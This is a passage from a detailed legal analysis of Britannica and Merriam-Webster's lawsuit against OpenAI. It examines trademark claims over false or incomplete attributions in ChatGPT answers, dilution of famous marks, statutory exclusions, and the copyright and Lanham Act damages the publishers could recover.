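That gap leads to what is probably OpenAI's best legal objection. The Supreme Court held in *Dastar* that "origin" means only the producer of the goods. Under that definition, Monty Python was not the origin of ABC's broadcast, and Britannica is not the origin of ChatGPT's answer. *Gilliam*'s reasoning about origin therefore looks doubtful, although the Second Circuit does not appear to have overruled it. The law firm Finnegan uses *Gilliam* and *Dastar* together to show how far unfair competition law protects artists against cuts to their work.

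Congress has also rewritten the statute since *Gilliam*. In 1976 a single provision covered false designations of origin and "any false description or representation". In 1988 Congress split it into two parts, one covering confusion about origin, sponsorship or approval, and the other covering false statements about a product's nature or qualities in commercial advertising or promotion. An article's completeness seems to be one of its qualities, but the publishers bring no false advertising claim under the second part.

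The publishers can still rely on the word "approval", arguing that users who see an apparently complete article under Britannica's name think Britannica approved that version. This is narrower than saying that users think nothing is missing, and the publishers would need evidence for it. A survey could show users an article shortened without notice and ask who decided what it should contain. If most answered "ChatGPT", that would seriously weaken the claim.

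McMahon's ruling against Cohere offers little help with undisclosed omissions. As quoted by Thompson Coburn, she objected to a defendant attributing "its own goods" to the trademark owner, but an abridged Britannica article is largely Britannica's own work.

Perplexity has relied on this distinction in a suit CNN brought partly over answers that accurately presented CNN's reporting and named CNN as the source. In its August motion to dismiss, Perplexity (2026) called those credits nominative fair use. OpenAI could say the same about crediting Britannica for a genuine passage. Britannica would reply that a missing sentence makes the credit misleading, but it would have to identify the sentence and explain why it matters.

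### Every summary leaves something out

A broad version of the omission theory would be unworkable, because if every undisclosed omission were a false designation, hardly anyone could safely name a source. Students quote two sentences from an encyclopaedia, newspapers report only the findings of a long study, and Britannica itself condenses what historians have written.

Users of AI tools may also expect a summary. In the Perplexity complaint, the publishers quote Perplexity's promise of "a clear, concise summary", and they accuse OpenAI of using summaries to take their readers. It is hard to argue both that users choose ChatGPT for its summaries and that they assume they are reading a full article. The publishers would have to answer that expectations depend on the request, and that a user who asks for the full text of Britannica's article expects all of it, even if one who asks what druids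 were expects a summary.

OpenAI could also object that the publishers are using trademark law to repeat a copyright complaint. Its success against Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim would not help much, because Stein dismissed that claim under a rule that overrides only state law, and the Lanham Act is federal. OpenAI would have to rely on *Dastar*, where the Supreme Court worried about trademark law becoming a second kind of copyright. Gurfein had raised a similar concern in *Gilliam*, writing that an author needs no additional claim when cutting the work already infringes copyright.

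Even if OpenAI had a licence to copy the articles, users could still mistake a cut article for a complete one, just as they could still mistake an invented paragraph for the publisher's own. The omission claim therefore differs from a copyright claim, provided that it depends on what users believe. If the publishers complain only that ChatGPT used some paragraphs and damaged their work, they are asking for control over editing, which is a matter for copyright law if the law covers it at all.

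### A passage with one warning missing

Suppose Britannica's article on willow trees contained this passage, invented here for illustration:

> Willow bark can relieve back pain in adults. Studies have followed patients for only a few weeks. People who are allergic to aspirin should not take it. It can cause bleeding in people who take blood thinners.

The passage limits its main claim by age, length of use, allergy and other medicines. A user asks ChatGPT for the passage word for word, and ChatGPT prints it in quotation marks under Britannica's name but omits the sentence about aspirin without marking the gap. A reader would naturally take the three remaining sentences for continuous text and might think Britannica had forgotten the warning. The publishers would have a fairly good claim, because the user asked for Britannica's exact text and the omission changed the advice.

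The trademark claim would be weaker if ChatGPT had instead dropped the last sentence, because readers know that quotations often stop before the end of a passage. Omitting the warning could be just as dangerous, but the claim depends on whether readers are mistaken about the source of the text or the source's approval of it, and OpenAI would argue that they were not.

Now suppose that ChatGPT labels the same three sentences "Excerpt from Britannica, shortened by ChatGPT", marks the gap with an ellipsis and links to the article. This is close to what the Supreme Court required of Prestonettes. The publishers would probably lose, even if some users never opened the link. The word "excerpt" alone would help OpenAI less, because readers could take the excerpt for a continuous passage and not know that a sentence was missing from the middle.

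ChatGPT might write that, according to Britannica, willow bark can relieve adults' back pain, although the studies were short and people on blood thinners risk bleeding. This is the publishers' weakest case, because readers don't expect a paraphrase to include every detail. If ChatGPT instead wrote that Britannica considers willow bark safe for all adults, that statement would be an invention, and the publishers could attack it under their first theory.

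The omission claim is strongest when ChatGPT presents a text as complete, explicitly or by clear implication, but has made an unmarked cut in the middle that changes the meaning. Merriam-Webster could have a similar claim if a user asked for its complete entry for a word with three meanings and ChatGPT presented the first meaning as the whole entry.

Modified text needs separate treatment because, if ChatGPT changes "should not take it" to "should take it with care" inside the quotation marks, Britannica never published the quoted words. Paragraph 69 seems to cover this kind of change, but the publishers would do better to call it a false quotation, because McMahon's ruling would then be relevant.

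### Copying too closely and too incompletely

The publishers accuse OpenAI of copying their articles and of presenting incomplete copies as if they were complete. The same copy can support both claims, just as a bootleg novel with a chapter missing infringes the author's copyright and can also mislead its buyers. In the Perplexity complaint, the publishers use the same answers about druids and physics for both claims. The court in *Gilliam* likewise found that Monty Python would probably succeed on both copyright and Lanham Act claims over the same edited programmes.

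An incomplete copy can still infringe copyright. In the authors' case over George R.R. Martin's novels, Judge Stein found that a ChatGPT summary could be an "abridgment or condensation" even though it left out many plot twists, according to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025).

The publishers would have to prove that an answer was substantially similar to the original to win on copyright, and that it departed substantially from the original if they rely on *Gilliam* for their trademark claim. An answer can meet both tests. The willow answer repeats three of Britannica's four sentences word for word, and omitting the fourth changes the advice. But the copyright claim generally gets weaker as ChatGPT leaves out more, and a version that keeps only a few facts may not infringe copyright.

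The omission claim conflicts more seriously with the publishers' argument against fair use. Courts consider how much of a work the defendant took and whether the result replaces the original. OpenAI could use the claim to argue that an answer with important parts missing is a poor replacement for Britannica. The publishers could reasonably reply that a user who doesn't know anything is missing has no reason to visit Britannica's website. An undisclosed omission can therefore make an incomplete copy a better substitute than an excerpt labeled as incomplete.

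OpenAI's efforts to avoid copyright infringement may cause some omissions. OpenAI says it limits how many words ChatGPT takes from one source, so a user who asks for a whole article may receive only parts of it. OpenAI could fix this without reproducing more of Britannica's text if ChatGPT said that it had shortened the article, or declined to reproduce it and gave the user a link.

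## Dilution: harm to a famous name without confusion

The false designation claim fails if users understand that ChatGPT wrote or shortened the text itself. The dilution claim, the other half of count 5, does not depend on what users understand about who wrote the text. *15 U.S.C. § 1125* lets the owner of a famous mark stop a diluting use "regardless of the presence or absence of actual or likely confusion". The owner doesn't have to compete with the defendant or show that it lost money.

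Lawyers often illustrate dilution with the example of Kodak pianos. Buyers might know that the camera company doesn't make pianos, but if enough unrelated businesses used the name, "Kodak" would no longer bring a single company to mind.

In the Ziff Davis case, Stein listed four elements that a plaintiff has to establish:

- The mark is famous.
- The defendant uses it in commerce.
- The defendant began using it after it became famous.
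- The use is likely to dilute the mark by blurring or tarnishment.

The third element should be easy for Britannica and Merriam-Webster to prove, since both were well known long before OpenAI existed. Use in commerce raises much the same arguments as it does for false designation. The remaining issues are fame, harm and several exclusions in the statute.

The publishers need to show only that dilution is likely. In *Moseley v. V Secret Catalogue* (2003), the Supreme Court read the first federal dilution statute, passed in 1995, to require actual dilution. Congress responded in 2006 by adopting the current likelihood standard and defining blurring and tarnishment separately.

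### One false answer, two kinds of harm

Suppose a user asks where Burr and Hamilton fought, and ChatGPT replies, "According to Britannica, the duel took place in Philadelphia." The duel was in Weehawken, New Jersey, and Britannica never said it was in Philadelphia.

The statute defines tarnishment as an association, arising from the similarity between a name and a famous mark, that harms the mark's reputation. A reader who knows about Weehawken might decide Britannica's editors have become careless. The Second Circuit has long accepted that linking a mark to shoddy goods can tarnish it, and a wrong fact is a very shoddy product for a company that sells reliable facts.

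Most readers don't know where the duel took place, though, so they will believe the answer and think no worse of Britannica until someone corrects them. A false answer tarnishes Britannica's name only among people who discover the mistake and blame Britannica, when they could just as easily blame ChatGPT. The statute doesn't require confusion, but this kind of tarnishment mostly depends on it, because a reader who realises that ChatGPT made up the sentence has little reason to doubt Britannica. The publishers could argue that people who keep seeing the name beside errors will come to distrust it anyway. That is possible, but they would need evidence.

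Blurring is an association that impairs the mark's distinctiveness. Courts may consider any relevant factor, including six that the statute lists:

- how similar the two marks are
- how distinctive the famous mark is
- whether its owner has substantially exclusive use of it
- how widely people recognise it
- whether the defendant intended to create an association with it
- whether people actually associate the two marks

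Most of these seem to favour Britannica, since ChatGPT uses the identical name and few other businesses do. But the Philadelphia answer doesn't obviously make "Britannica" less distinctive, because the reader still connects the name with one publisher and is only mistaken about what that publisher wrote.

Blurring would have to happen more gradually, through many false credits rather than a few. If ChatGPT attached Britannica's name to enough text from other sources, "according to Britannica" might come to mean little more than "according to a reference work".

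The publishers allege "blurring and/or tarnishment", in Reed Smith's summary, so they have not had to choose. Tarnishment fits their accusation much better.

### Whether there is a second mark

OpenAI could object that neither kind of harm can arise here because there is no second mark. Both definitions require a similarity between the famous mark and "a mark or trade name", which seems to assume two marks, such as Kodak for cameras and Kodak for pianos. ChatGPT uses only Britannica's own name, and uses it to refer to Britannica.

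The Second Circuit accepted a similar argument in *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010). The jeweller Tiffany had sued eBay for using its name to advertise jewellery on a site where many of the supposed Tiffany items were counterfeit. The court rejected the dilution claim because eBay had used the name to refer to genuine Tiffany products, so no second mark or product could blur or tarnish Tiffany's mark.

The publishers can answer that eBay didn't sell the counterfeits itself, as the court also noted, whereas OpenAI's system produces the false text and delivers it to the user. On that view, an invented Britannica entry is like a counterfeit Tiffany ring, a second product under the same name. The argument works quite well for a whole invented entry, but it is less convincing for one wrong sentence in ChatGPT's own answer, and weaker still for a genuine passage with a paragraph missing, since Britannica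 wrote what remains.

Stein has not ruled on this objection. In both of the dilution cases that reached him, OpenAI challenged only whether the marks were famous.

### How famous a mark has to be

A mark is famous if "the general consuming public of the United States" widely recognises it as identifying the source of its owner's goods or services. Being well known among librarians, teachers or lexicographers is not enough. The statute suggests four things for courts to consider:

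- how long, how heavily and how widely the owner or others have advertised and publicised the mark
- the amount and geographic reach of sales under it
- how many people actually recognise it
- whether the owner has registered it federally

Hu (2017), in *TM Dilution Claims Over Trojan Condoms' 'XOXO' Tossed*, reported that a New York judge dismissed a dilution claim by the owners of the XOXO clothing line against the maker of Trojan condoms, finding that a large advertising budget did not show enough fame.

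Britannica should find it easier to prove fame than a clothing line would. Its name has appeared on encyclopaedias since the eighteenth century, and generations of Americans came across it in schools, libraries and homes. OpenAI might argue that this fame is fading, since Britannica stopped printing the encyclopaedia in 2012 and many younger people look things up on Wikipedia. A national survey would be better evidence than either side's account of the name's history. Thomas McCarthy, who wrote a leading treatise on trademark law, has suggested that about 75% of the public should recognise a mark before it counts as famous.

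The plaintiffs must prove that each mark is famous separately. Many people who know the name "Britannica" may not recognise the company's thistle logo, so a court could protect the name against dilution but not the logo. Merriam-Webster can't rely on Britannica's fame, and its own name has a more complicated history.

### Who may use "Webster's"

Noah Webster published *An American Dictionary of the English Language* in 1828. After he died in 1843, George and Charles Merriam bought the rights to it, and their company spent decades trying, largely without success, to keep other publishers from using his name. The Supreme Court explained in *G. & C. Merriam v. Syndicate Publishing* (1915) that when the copyright in a book expires, the name it was sold under also becomes public property. Anyone could then sell a "Webster's" dictionary, although courts made some rivals add a notice that their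 dictionaries did not come from the original publisher.

The company took the name Merriam-Webster in 1982. In 1991 it sued Random House, which had retitled its college dictionary *Webster's College Dictionary* and sold it in a red jacket, the color Merriam-Webster used for its own. According to *Merriam-Webster Inc v. Random House Inc* (Winter, 1994), the jury in a four-week trial found that "Webster's" was generic for dictionaries, meaning that it names a kind of product rather than one company's version of it. But the jury also found that Random House had copied the look of Merriam-Webster's jacket and diluted an unregistered mark, "Webster's Collegiate". Merriam-Webster won a judgment of about $4 million.

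The Second Circuit overturned the whole judgment. On dilution, which was a matter of New York law in 1994, Winter pointed out that the phrase "Webster's Collegiate" did not appear on Merriam-Webster's jacket, where the title was "Webster's Ninth New Collegiate Dictionary". The phrase also combined a generic word with a descriptive one, and other publishers had used "Webster's" and "college" for so long that Random House could not have diluted whatever rights Merriam-Webster had.

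Part of the reasoning behind that defeat now helps Merriam-Webster. Winter thought the "fatal flaw" in its case was an unstated premise that its name and logo were too weak to distinguish the two dictionaries. The jury had found the opposite, and he agreed that the company had promoted its full name consistently on many reference books. If the name "Merriam-Webster" was strong enough to prevent confusion between two red dictionaries, it is presumably strong enough to identify the company in a ChatGPT answer.

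A strong mark isn't necessarily famous, however. Winter was considering people who buy dictionaries, whereas the federal statute requires fame among the general public. Merriam-Webster has good evidence of wider recognition, including a popular free website and a "word of the year" that newspapers report every December. But some people who say they recognise "Merriam-Webster" may only know "Webster's". A careful survey would control for this by including an invented name, such as "Miller-Webster", and subtracting the share of people who claim to recognise it.

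Merriam-Webster probably has no dilution claim when ChatGPT writes only "Webster's defines the word as", because "Webster's" on its own is generic and dilution law does not protect generic terms.

### Stein's rulings for the newspapers and Mashable

Stein has twice decided whether a publisher had alleged enough fame to sue OpenAI for dilution. In an opinion issued in the Southern District of New York on 4 April 2025, he considered a claim by several newspapers, including the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, the Denver Post and the Mercury News of San Jose. They alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had tarnished their marks by putting them on "lower-quality and inaccurate writing". Britannica makes a similar allegation.

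The newspapers alleged ten kinds of facts to show that their marks were famous. They said that each paper was more than a century old and had a general readership, and that together the papers circulated in all 50 states, reached millions of people in print and online, and owned more than 40,000 copyright registrations for work published under the marks. They also said that national broadcasters such as CNN and Fox News had picked up their stories, and that the four papers named above had won 30 Pulitzer Prizes between them. Stein called these allegations "a far cry" from the bare assertions that had failed in the cases OpenAI cited, including the XOXO case.

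His standard was not very demanding. The Mercury News is a regional paper, and most people in Florida or Maine have probably never heard of it. If its fame is plausible enough to survive a motion to dismiss, Britannica's should be too.

Ziff Davis did much worse in December 2025, when Stein allowed its dilution claim for the Mashable mark and dismissed it for Lifehacker, CNET, ZDNET, PCMag, BabyCenter and IGN. Audience size doesn't explain the difference, since Mashable averaged 12.9 million visitors a month and the other six ranged from 3.2 million to 23.9 million.

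Stein reasoned that dilution law protects marks, not brands or publications. Ziff Davis had alleged that Mashable did its publishing, won its awards and earned its revenue "under the MASHABLE Mark", but had not alleged the same for its other marks. It argued that the public obviously knows each publication by its mark. Stein replied that Ziff Davis had not alleged this in its complaint. Ziff Davis had also given revenue only for whole categories, such as technology and shopping, and had not described how it advertised each mark.

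The distinction seems formal, since a reader who knows the website IGN knows it as IGN. But the ruling was available to Britannica's lawyers before they filed. A passage of the complaint quoted by Piracy Monitor refers to the publishers' "famous trademarks", and on Stein's reasoning that label alone would not be enough. The publishers would need to connect facts about readership, revenue and publicity to "Britannica" and to "Merriam-Webster" separately. Combined figures for the two companies might fail for the same reason as Ziff Davis's revenue categories. If the complaint has this gap, the publishers could probably fix it by amending the complaint.

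A post on Barry Sookman's blog says the Ziff Davis ruling confirms that a publisher can sue for dilution when its famous mark appears on AI output that contains none of its content. That is accurate for the Mashable claim, but OpenAI had not argued otherwise.

The newspapers also sued under New York's dilution statute, a claim Britannica did not bring. Stein let that claim proceed, rejecting Microsoft's argument that the statute unconstitutionally regulates business in other states. The version of New York law that Winter applied required a distinctive mark but not a nationally famous one. A similar claim would have given Merriam-Webster a fallback if a court decided that its name is well known only among people who use dictionaries.

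### The exclusions

Section 1125(c)(3) excludes fair use, news reporting and commentary, and noncommercial use from dilution liability, even when the use harms a famous mark. These exclusions apply only to dilution, so OpenAI could defeat the dilution claim on one of them and still lose on false designation.

The fair use exclusion protects nominative and descriptive uses of a mark "other than as a designation of source for the person's own goods or services". Its listed examples are comparative advertising, parody, criticism and comment. OpenAI would argue that it sells its product as ChatGPT and uses the name Britannica only to refer to Britannica.

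The limit on designating a source was central to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC* (2023). VIP sold a squeaky dog toy called Bad Spaniels, shaped like a bottle of Jack Daniel's whiskey. The fair use exclusion expressly covers parody, but the Court held that it does not protect a parody used as a trademark, and VIP had conceded that it used the Bad Spaniels name and design as trademarks for its own toy. The Court said the exclusion "has its own exclusion", and the notes to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *15.32 Trademark Dilution (15 U.S.C. § 1125(c))*, quote that line.

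OpenAI has made no such concession. The publishers could argue that "According to Britannica" identifies Britannica to users as the source of the words that follow, and that those words are OpenAI's product. They could also use OpenAI's reading of *Dastar* against it, by arguing that if OpenAI, and not Britannica, is the origin of ChatGPT's answers, then OpenAI has put another company's name on its own goods as their source.

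A court might find that argument strained, because VIP used its mark as a brand and OpenAI doesn't market anything as Britannica. The publishers' simpler reply is that the exclusion covers only a "fair" use, and that crediting a company with words it never published is not fair. As in the confusion claim, this reply should work against an invented entry but not against an accurate citation.

The exclusion for "all forms of news reporting and news commentary" has no fairness requirement. A newspaper that misquoted Britannica in a news story would be safe from a dilution claim. OpenAI could seek the same protection when ChatGPT summarises current events, though it is unclear whether a chatbot's answer counts as news reporting. The question hardly matters for most of what people look up in Britannica, because material such as the location of a duel in 1804 or the definition of "plagiarize" isn't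 news.

The exclusion for noncommercial use can threaten the publishers' claim even though ChatGPT is a commercial product, because some courts treat speech as noncommercial whenever it does more than propose a sale. In *Mattel v. MCA Records* (2002), the Ninth Circuit applied the exclusion to the pop song "Barbie Girl", which was sold for profit, because the song also made fun of Barbie. OpenAI could similarly argue that an answer about American history is not an advertisement.

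The publishers would reply that the Supreme Court narrowed this exclusion in *Jack Daniel's*. The Ninth Circuit had treated VIP's toy as noncommercial because it conveyed a humorous message. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that Congress's limit on the fair use exclusion would otherwise have no effect. But that reasoning applies to someone who uses a mark to designate the source of its own goods, so the publishers would again have to show that OpenAI does this. They could also argue that Britannica's name helps to sell subscriptions by making answers look more trustworthy, but this reply is weaker because Barbie's name also helped to sell the song.

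OpenAI could also challenge the tarnishment provision under the First Amendment, arguing that it penalises only speech that makes a trademark look bad. VIP tried this when its case returned to the trial court, but The IPKat (2025) reports that the judge refused to consider the argument because VIP had not pleaded it. OpenAI still has time to plead it, though the argument seems weaker for a false statement about who wrote a paragraph than for VIP's joke about whiskey.

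### Proving that a false answer hurts Britannica

As the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) recounts, the Supreme Court left the lower courts to decide the ordinary questions of whether the dog toy infringed or diluted Jack Daniel's marks. According to the law firm Fenwick, the trial judge then found that buyers were unlikely to be confused but that the toy, with its jokes about dog excrement, tarnished the whiskey's marks. The judge barred VIP from selling the toy.

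On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision and ordered judgment for VIP. Kline, in *Ninth Circuit Rejects Jack Daniel's Tarnishment Claim Against “Bad Spaniels” Parody*, explains that the court required fame, similarity and harm to reputation to be judged for the particular marks at issue. *It's Hard for Parodic Products to Tarnish Famous Trademarks* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, predicts an "uphill challenge" for trademark owners if this remains the standard.

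The ruling doesn't bind Stein, and it involved a parody, which Britannica's case does not. That difference matters because, as TAGAlliances' *A Tarnished Legal Theory and a Reversal* notes, a parody's expressive character can still affect whether it is likely to harm a reputation. People who see Bad Spaniels get the joke and don't think Jack Daniel's put excrement in its whiskey, but a false credit to Britannica gives readers no sign that they shouldn't take it seriously.

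The Second Circuit is also strict about proof. In *Starbucks v. Wolfe's Borough Coffee* (2009), Starbucks objected to a small roaster's dark coffee called "Charbucks". Its survey found that about 30% of people immediately associated the name with Starbucks, and that most of those would have a negative impression of a coffee called Charbucks. The court held that this did not establish tarnishment, because Starbucks should have asked whether the name would make people think less of Starbucks. Starbucks also lost its blurring claim when the case returned to the Second Circuit in 2013, even though the survey showed some association.

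ILN IP Insider's *The Theory of Dilution Crosses the Pond* (2026) argues that US courts still sometimes wrongly find dilution from association alone, when the statute also requires impairment or harm. The distinction matters a great deal to Britannica, which can easily prove only association, since everyone who reads "According to Britannica" thinks of Britannica.

The publishers would therefore need a survey about their own reputation. They could show one group a false ChatGPT answer credited to Britannica and another group the same answer with no credit, tell both groups that the answer is wrong, and ask how much they trust Britannica. If the first group trusted it noticeably less, that would be good evidence of tarnishment. OpenAI would object that ChatGPT's users aren't normally told when an answer is wrong. The publishers could add a third group that sees the credited answer without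 the correction, but that group might well trust Britannica as much as before.

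## The money the publishers could recover

The publishers are seeking an unspecified amount of money, according to heise online. Ticong lists statutory damages, actual damages, restitution of profits, attorneys' fees and costs, along with a permanent injunction. Actual damages compensate for a proven loss. Statutory damages need no such proof, because a court, or a jury if either side wants one, picks a sum from a range set by law. Restitution of profits would make OpenAI hand over what it earned from the violation.

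The law does not allow every kind of recovery for every claim. In their suit against Perplexity, Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster ask for the same kinds of recovery, in the same words, under each copyright count and the trademark count. The table shows which requests against OpenAI a court could grant under each law.

| Request | Copyright (counts 1–4) | False designation of origin | Dilution |
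|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory damages | Yes, if the publishers registered in time | No | No |
| Actual damages | Yes, as an alternative to statutory damages | Yes, and the court may raise them up to threefold | Only with proof of wilful intent |
| OpenAI's profits | Yes, in addition to actual damages | Yes, if the court finds it fair | Only with proof of wilful intent |
| Attorneys' fees | At the court's discretion, if the publishers registered in time | Only in an exceptional case | Only in an exceptional case, with proof of wilful intent |
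| Costs | At the court's discretion | Yes, if the court finds it fair | Only with proof of wilful intent |

The Lanham Act allows statutory damages only for counterfeit marks and abusive domain names, and the publishers bring neither claim. The large sums that people associate with AI lawsuits could therefore come only from the copyright counts.

### What the copying cost Britannica

Under § 504 of the Copyright Act, the publishers can choose between statutory and actual damages at any time before final judgment. If they choose actual damages, they can also recover any of OpenAI's profits from the infringement that those damages don't already cover.

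One kind of loss is revenue from visits that ChatGPT diverted. In the Perplexity complaint, the publishers count more than one billion sessions on Britannica's main website in 2024. If ChatGPT diverted 1% of them and each would have earned Britannica two cents (both figures are invented), the loss would be $200,000 a year. That would overstate the recoverable loss, because it includes visits lost when ChatGPT gave people a bare fact, which copyright law allows.

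A lost licence fee is probably worth more. In *On Davis v. The Gap* (2001), the Second Circuit held that a designer could recover the fair market value of a licence after a model wore his eyewear in an advertisement without his permission. But it rejected his claim to a share of the profits because he had cited the parent company's net sales of $1.668 billion without connecting them to the advertisement.

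Other publishers' licensing deals give some idea of the price. heise online reports that the German publisher Axel Springer licensed its texts to OpenAI for a seven-figure sum. The Next Web's *Encyclopedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster sue OpenAI* (2026) mentions a News Corp deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year, and another in which Amazon pays the British publisher Reach according to use. The Reach deal may be the best model for the retrieval claim, since a court could multiply a fee by the number of times ChatGPT used Britannica's pages. But news companies also sell new reporting every day, which an encyclopaedia mostly doesn't.

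The failed licensing talks help the publishers show that they were willing to license their articles, and OpenAI's deals with other publishers suggest that a market for such licenses existed. But no account of the talks includes a price, and a court would ask what a willing buyer would have paid, not what Britannica hoped to get. OpenAI could also argue that it walked away because the articles were worth little to it.

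OpenAI's profits are harder to recover. The publishers would need to prove only gross revenue, after which OpenAI would have to prove its costs and the share of its earnings that came from sources other than the infringement. Under *On Davis*, however, the revenue must be reasonably connected to the infringement, so ChatGPT's total sales would not be enough. OpenAI's value as a company, which Angelo put at $730 billion, would not be enough either, because it reflects investors' expectations of future earnings, not profits from the infringement.

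### Did the publishers register in time?

Statutory damages would spare the publishers most of these problems. A court can award $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If OpenAI proved that it had no reason to know it was infringing, the court could lower the minimum to $200.

The publishers can recover only one award of statutory damages per work, even if OpenAI infringed the same article, such as "Tourism", in training, in retrieval and in an answer. The number of users makes no difference either. In *Arista Records v. Lime Group* (2011), a Manhattan judge rejected the record companies' argument that they could collect separately for each user who had shared a song, an approach that could have produced damages in the trillions. The retrieval and output claims would therefore add nothing to the statutory damages for an article if the publishers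 had already won on training, but they would matter a great deal if training turned out to be fair use.

Under Section 412, an owner cannot recover statutory damages or attorney's fees for an infringement that began before the owner registered the work with the Copyright Office. For a published work, the owner has a grace period of three months from first publication in which to register. Courts generally treat a continuing series of similar infringements as having begun with the first one, so registering later does not make these remedies available for the copies that follow.

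The publishers rely on registered collective works as well as the registered dictionary in their complaint against OpenAI, according to *Britannica and Merriam-Webster*, an analysis from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. ChatGPT wrote the analysis, so it is weak evidence of what the complaint contains.

It does agree with the Perplexity complaint, in which the publishers list 14 registrations. Twelve are for collective works that together contain nearly 100,000 online articles. The other two are for the printed *New Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the eleventh edition of *Merriam-Webster's Collegiate Dictionary*.

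The 12 online registrations have numbers within a span of 71 consecutive numbers, which suggests that Britannica applied for them at about the same time. If it applied shortly before suing Perplexity in September 2025, it has a serious problem, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 more than two years earlier. The numbers also begin with "TXu", the Copyright Office's prefix for unpublished text, and the grace period covers only published works. OpenAI might question that label, since anyone could read the articles online. But in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022) the Supreme Court held that an honest mistake of fact or law in an application does not invalidate a registration.

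The publishers' claims over the two printed works look safer. The dictionary came out in 2003, and if Merriam-Webster registered it before OpenAI first copied it, § 412 does not bar statutory damages or attorney's fees. According to Ticong, the publishers say that ChatGPT took its definition of "plagiarize" from the print edition. The earlier registration of the printed encyclopaedia might similarly protect online articles whose text first appeared in it.

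A ruling that training was fair use could help Britannica with this deadline, because the first infringement would then be the first unlawful retrieval or answer rather than the training. For some works, that might have come after registration, though it seems unlikely for a collection of thousands of popular articles.

Late registration would also prevent the publishers from recovering attorney's fees for the copyright claims. Section 412 would not prevent OpenAI, if it won, from asking the court to make the publishers pay its fees, though courts are reluctant to do that when the losing side's position was reasonable.

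### One encyclopaedia or 100,000 articles?

The number of works affects the total more than any other factor. The first row below treats every article as a separate work, with the count rounded up to 100,000. The second row is hypothetical and assumes that the publishers rely on the same 14 registered works as in the Perplexity case.

| Works | Minimum ($750 each) | Ordinary maximum ($30,000 each) | Maximum if wilful ($150,000 each) |
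|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 articles | $75 million | $3 billion | $15 billion |
| 14 registered works | $10,500 | $420,000 | $2.1 million |

The Copyright Act supports the second row. For statutory damages, "all the parts of a compilation or derivative work constitute one work". Compilations include collective works, and the Act lists an encyclopaedia as an example of a collective work.

The Second Circuit applied the rule strictly in *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010). Two songwriters had released albums called *Songs for Dogs* and *Songs for Cats*, and a distributor sold digital copies without permission. The songwriters had registered some songs separately, and the distributor had also sold songs individually, but the court allowed only one award per album because the songwriters themselves had issued the songs as albums. The awards totaled $2,400.

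In *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), the same court allowed an award for each song. The record companies had offered the songs individually as well as on albums, so each song counted as a separate work.

Britannica would argue that its website is closer to *EMI*. Each article has its own page, and a reader can open "Tourism" without seeing the rest of the encyclopaedia. Registering the articles together should not settle the matter, since separate registration did not help the songwriters in *Bryant*.

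OpenAI would answer that a song on iTunes had its own price, whereas Britannica sells subscriptions to the whole collection, and could add that Britannica registered the articles as parts of collective works. The smaller count seems more likely to prevail, but Britannica has a respectable argument under *EMI*, and both sides would fight hard over this point because so much money depends on it. There is little to dispute about the dictionary, because individual definitions in a printed book, such as that of "plagiarize," are not issued separately. Merriam-Webster could therefore probably recover no more than $150,000 for the whole edition.

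Whether each article counts as a separate work matters much less for the claims about ChatGPT's answers, because the publishers can recover only for the works they prove OpenAI infringed. The best-known examples involve three Britannica articles and the dictionary. For those four works, the publishers would recover between $3,000 and $600,000. To recover billions for the answers alone, they would have to find infringing copies of tens of thousands of articles.

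A court wouldn't have to award the maximum. Under *Bryant*, courts consider, among other things, the infringer's state of mind, what it saved and earned, what the owner lost, and the need to deter others. Juries can still award high damages. The $1 billion verdict in *Cox*, later overturned on appeal, came to about $99,830 for each of 10,017 works.

The Next Web compares Britannica's suit with the $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and book authors. The settlement came to roughly $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, and at the same rate 100,000 articles would come to $300 million. But the authors could count books individually, and their strongest claim was that Anthropic had downloaded them from pirate libraries. Songs are also easier to count than encyclopaedia articles. *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (Hong, 2026) reports that the music publishers want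 up to $150,000 for each song and $25,000 for each removal of copyright information. Britannica did not bring a claim over removed copyright information. Such a claim has its own statutory damages and does not depend on when the owner registered the copyright.

### Was the copying wilful?

The $150,000 maximum applies only to wilful infringement. In *Island Software v. Microsoft* (2005), the Second Circuit said that an infringer acts wilfully if it knows it is infringing, recklessly disregards the owner's rights or deliberately avoids finding out.

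The November 2024 talks are useful evidence that OpenAI knew the publishers objected to unpaid copying, but they don't prove anything about its state of mind when it trained GPT-4, well over a year earlier.

OpenAI will say that it declined a licence because it believed it didn't need one. That belief can be honest even if a court later finds it wrong, and it became easier to defend in 2025, when a California judge ruled that Anthropic's use of books for training was fair use. The argument is less convincing for near-verbatim answers, because OpenAI trains its models not to give them. The publishers would have a stronger case for wilfulness if internal records showed that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was reproducing Britannica articles and did little to stop it.

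### What a false credit is worth

For false designation of origin, § 1117(a) of the Lanham Act lets the publishers recover their damages and OpenAI's profits, "subject to the principles of equity", which means the court must find the award fair.

The publishers need better evidence to win damages than to win an injunction. In the Second Circuit, a plaintiff must show either that consumers were actually confused or that the defendant set out to deceive them. If the plaintiff shows intent to deceive, the court presumes confusion. The publishers would then have to prove their loss. They might find schools that cancelled subscriptions after seeing false answers attributed to Britannica, or claim the cost of corrective advertising. A court can triple damages, but only those the publishers have proven.

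The publishers do not have to prove wilfulness to recover profits. The Supreme Court settled this in *Romag Fasteners v. Fossil* (2020), a dispute over handbags made with counterfeit magnetic snaps. A jury had found that Fossil acted with "callous disregard" for Romag's rights but not wilfully, so the lower courts refused to award profits. The Supreme Court held that wilfulness is not an absolute requirement, but called the defendant's mental state "a highly important consideration".

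According to Reed Smith, the publishers allege that OpenAI has "actual knowledge" of their trademarks. That is surely true, but it proves very little because almost everyone has heard of Britannica. The important question is whether OpenAI knew about the false credits and could have prevented them with reasonable effort. The licensing talks are weak evidence that it knew, because they were about paying for articles, and there is no report that the publishers complained about invented text. The lawsuit itself is better notice. If ChatGPT has kept inventing Britannica entries since March 2026, OpenAI can't easily claim it was unaware of the problem.

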